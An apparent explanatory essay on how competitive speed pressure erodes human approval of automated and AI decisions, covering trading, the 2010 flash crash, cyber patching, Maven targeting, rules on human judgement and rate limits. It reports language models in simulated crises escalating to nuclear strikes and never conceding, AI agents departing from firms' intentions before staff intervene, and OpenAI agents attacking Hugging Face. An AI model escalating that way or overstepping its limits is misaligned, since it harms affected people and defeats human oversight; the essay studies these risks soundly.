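Suppose an employee has to spend five minutes approving each decision. At Standard speed, the process takes 9.6 minutes, and removing the approval step would make it about twice as fast. On Ultrafast, it takes 5 minutes and 20 seconds, and removing the approval step would make it 16 times as fast. The approval takes up about half of the total time at Standard speed and 94% on Ultrafast.

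Suppose two trading firms notice the same underpriced share. The first to buy it makes $10,000, and if they buy at the same moment, they split the profit. A firm that acts without human approval is faster but loses an average of $3,000 to mistakes. The table shows what one firm earns on average.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps human approval | $5,000 | $0 |
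| Firm drops it | $7,000 | $2,000 |

The firm earns more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn $2,000 each instead of $5,000. Both would gain from an agreement to keep approval, but each would also gain by breaking it.

If mistakes cost a firm more than $5,000 on average, it does better to keep its employee, even when competing against a faster rival. A firm whose customers bear most of the losses from mistakes will therefore delegate more readily than one that bears them itself.

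This pressure is weak or absent in many decisions. A hospital choosing a new scanner has no rival that gains by choosing first. A government preparing for a budget vote on a fixed date gains little by finishing a week early, so it may as well use that week for more analysis. An online shop can reverse a bad price change within minutes, so an employee can review the change after it takes effect. Many other decisions wait for experiments or suppliers, and a faster model doesn't shorten those waits.

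### The flash crash and AI traders

Trading programs competed at high speed long before language models. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

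An investor wanted to protect its shares against a fall by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then resold those contracts to one another and doubled the volume, the program would sell 3,600, even though no new investors were buying.

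The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and buyers returned. The E-mini recovered first, followed by SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The program kept selling as the market rose, until 2:51.

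One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has happened, but the pause may have interrupted programs that were reacting to one another's trades. At 750 tokens per second, a current model could write 3,750 tokens of reasoning in that time, or about 2,800 words.

US regulators later introduced wider halts. Since 2013, stock trading across the country has stopped for 15 minutes whenever the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, except late in the day. Another rule can pause trading in a single stock if its price moves too far too quickly.

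Regulators now worry that AI agents could set off similar spirals. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that agents could amplify a crisis if they respond alike to the same event. She says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so this is a concern about the future. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding.

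In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said AI agents acting legitimately for customers could speed up mass withdrawals and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to UA.News' *Fed’s Barr warns of AI risks to financial system*. In a bank run, depositors compete to withdraw first because the bank may run out of cash before it has paid everyone. A customer whose agent moves money within seconds of bad news has an advantage over one who waits until morning. Deposit insurance weakens the incentive to rush for customers whose savings it fully covers.

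The Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setting body, says AI agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

### Cyber attacks and repairs

When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, attackers often exploit it before defenders repair it. The security firm Mandiant estimates that exploitation begins an average of seven days before a repair, or patch, is available, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026). Organisations can then take weeks to install the patch. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's annual study of data breaches, CPO Magazine reports.

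If Mandiant's and Verizon's figures applied to the same flaw, attackers would have about 50 days to use it. This is a rough illustration, because Mandiant's figure is a mean and Verizon's is a median, and they may cover different flaws. Security Boulevard argues that faster patching can't close the gap because it doesn't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. But installing the patch accounts for 43 of the 50 days in this example, so faster patching could protect many organisations that attackers haven't reached yet.

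The volume of work may explain much of the delay. Organisations patched 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of critical flaws they had to patch grew by 50%. If they had repaired exactly as many as before, the share would have fallen to

38% ÷ 1.5 ≈ 25%

The data end in October 2025, so this year's AI models didn't cause the decline. But these models could make it worse, even when defenders use them. Breeden says AI is uncovering many vulnerabilities that need patches, and attackers can study a new patch to work out which flaw it repairs. Finding flaws faster may therefore help attackers if organisations don't also install patches faster.

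A fast model can shorten the time it takes to write a patch, but organisations also have to test it and choose a safe time to install it. Testing matters because a faulty update can do widespread harm, as in 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world.

Some defences don't depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security vendor Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, recommends first repairing the flaws that attackers can reach and containing the rest. Containment can mean disconnecting a suspicious computer from the network, which people can usually reverse within minutes. That makes it a better candidate for automation than an untested change to a hospital's main database. Breeden also asks whether banks need systems that let one take over another's basic services during an attack.

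### Choosing military targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers military intelligence on one map and suggests targets and ways to strike them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it helped the United States strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. In earlier exercises, a US Army corps with about 20 people choosing targets matched the performance of a unit of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

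It is unclear how much of the pace in Iran was due to AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance there, so Al-Monitor (2026) describes Maven's central role as an assumption. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, and after three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 targets per day. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that armed forces already used AI for targeting, but that the scale and pace appear to be new.

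Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said that before such tools, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour job, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to one hour, an analyst could finish in 1 hour and 18 minutes, or still take ten hours and spend nine of them on analysis. The reported tenfold rise in strikes suggests that commanders used much of the time saved to strike more targets.

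RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, says AI can cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people make the final decision on what to shoot. Critics quoted by Tech Brew think human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can examine targets at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without weakening judgement, though it gives no error rates to check this against.

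### Simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of simulated countries during a 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all of the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A review, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), describes a later study in which 12 newer models gave similar results and enhanced reasoning did not remove the danger.

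Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Actions were scored from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median score of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175, which is nuclear posturing, without a deadline and 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack, with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents made an already extreme choice worse.

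The deadlines limited the number of turns, so they didn't force the models to think faster. GPT-5.2 may have treated escalation as its last chance to avoid defeat. Payne also acknowledges that the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A single output stream running at 750 tokens per second could produce that much text in 23 minutes. Yet no model chose any of the eight available concessions.

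The models that played these games are no longer the most advanced, and the games don't show how officers would use an AI adviser. People might also have escalated in the same scenarios, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom Payne cites, found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

Delay can be useful in a crisis for reasons other than the extra thinking it allows. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that leaders sometimes need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards air strikes, but after several days he chose a naval blockade, which also gave the Soviet government time to reconsider. An American system that did a week's reasoning in an hour would not have given Soviet leaders that extra time.

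### Rules on human judgement in war

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't set a minimum time for that judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term, and the directive excludes autonomous systems used in cyberspace.

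In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the rule more specific. It would require operators to have ways to supervise and stop a weapon, and it would ban the use of AI for decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon, which President Trump had ordered that month to rewrite the directive.

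The Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI encourage continuous monitoring. When a congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

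Officials also face pressure to approve equipment quickly under a Pentagon memorandum on drone defences. It requires them to treat delay as an operational risk and to justify every refusal in writing, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If they haven't acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. These rules make refusing more work than approving, though they cover permission to use the equipment, not decisions made by AI.

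### Using the saved time for more thought

A faster model can also give people more time to decide. Suppose an online service fails, and an agent has to test five possible causes one after another. Each test takes 15,000 tokens of reasoning and one minute of checks. The agent needs 28 minutes at Standard speed but less than 7 at Ultrafast. With Ultrafast, an engineer could spend 10 minutes examining the proposed repair, and the service would still be back 11 minutes sooner than at Standard speed with no review.

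OpenAI says its teams use Ultrafast to read logs, test explanations and help prepare repairs, while engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. It hasn't published figures on whether its outages have become shorter.

Public institutions could benefit most from faster reasoning when a decision has a fixed deadline. Suppose a central bank has 60 hours over a weekend to decide what to do about a failing bank, and an agent needs 10 hours to analyse each option. The agent can analyse six options, each informed by the results of the last. If it worked 2.3 times as fast, like the agent whose tools took 40% of its time, it could analyse 13. Officials would still need time to read and question the results.

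Breeden wants central banks to use AI to combine many kinds of data and work out how a crisis might develop, possibly with a simulation of the whole financial system. Better warnings could let officials act before a panic begins, while they still have time to consult one another.

### Halts, delays, approvals and rate limits

An automatic halt on an exchange stops everyone who trades there, so no firm loses to a faster rival by stopping. But investors can't sell when they most want to, and some may rush to sell before a halt begins. China suspended its market-wide halt in January 2016 after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Breeden says regulators could explore similar halts or "kill switches" for markets that use AI agents. An exchange that acts alone may send traders elsewhere, unless other markets follow its prices, as SPY seems to have followed the E-mini in 2010. A firm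 can always switch off its own faulty agents, but it will miss trades while they are off.

Minimum delays help only if someone uses the time. A bank that holds a suspicious payment overnight gains little if nobody looks at it before morning. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, and a bank might lose depositors if it were the only one to require a day's notice for large withdrawals. A country can more safely adopt a delay on its own if its forces could survive an attack and respond later. If an attack could destroy those forces, its leaders would have more reason to delegate the response to machines.

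Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve every action an agent takes. If an agent took 1,000 actions per day and each approval took five minutes, approving them all would take about 83 hours. If only 1% were irreversible, approving just those would take 50 minutes. A firm can benefit from requiring approval for irreversible actions even if its rivals don't, because the rule prevents its own agents from deleting its records or sending away its money without approval. The rule is a greater disadvantage when a rival can win by acting first.

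Reviewers also have to actually check an agent's decision before approving it. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs a company that sells decision software to banks, recommends showing reviewers what information the agent used and how it reached its conclusion. He also suggests tracking how often people correct the agent.

A rule for irreversible actions can miss harm that builds up from many small ones. No single order in the flash crash would have looked alarming, so a limit on the rate of selling might have worked better. The program had a limit of 9% of the previous minute's volume, but this allowed it to sell faster as volume rose. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 per minute. If the investor had spread the sales evenly over five hours, the program would have sold 250 per minute.

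The slower sale would have left the investor exposed to a falling market for longer. In other settings, a strict limit can stop an agent from responding fast enough to an emergency. But an organisation can set a limit without its rivals' agreement. A bank can cap how much money an agent moves per hour, and a website can slow requests from outside agents whatever their owners want. The cap has to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, or a thousand copies could together do a thousand times as much as one.

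### Pacing AI development

Some people in the industry want to slow the development of AI itself. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had over 1,100 signatories according to Bolling (2026) in *When the machine should stop and call a human*. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar call in an essay, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. War on the Rocks summarises their shared position as wanting AI to advance slowly enough for safety research, testing and governance to keep up.

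Slower development would delay useful products and scientific results, and companies would lose income. A company that slowed down alone would gain time to test its models, but its rivals could take its customers and continue at full speed. It faces a choice like that of the two trading firms, and an agreement to slow down would again need a way to detect and punish cheating.

War on the Rocks warns of "performative restraint", in which companies announce limits but still decide what those limits mean. It cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on powerful AI systems, after which development continued. It accepts that voluntary measures have some value, since OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and let outsiders investigate. But those investigators relied largely on data from OpenAI, and disclosing an incident afterward doesn't show whether development should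 have gone ahead.

Slowing the development of new models also wouldn't stop companies from running existing ones faster. For example, a pause in training wouldn't by itself have prevented OpenAI from launching Ultrafast, which speeds up an existing model.
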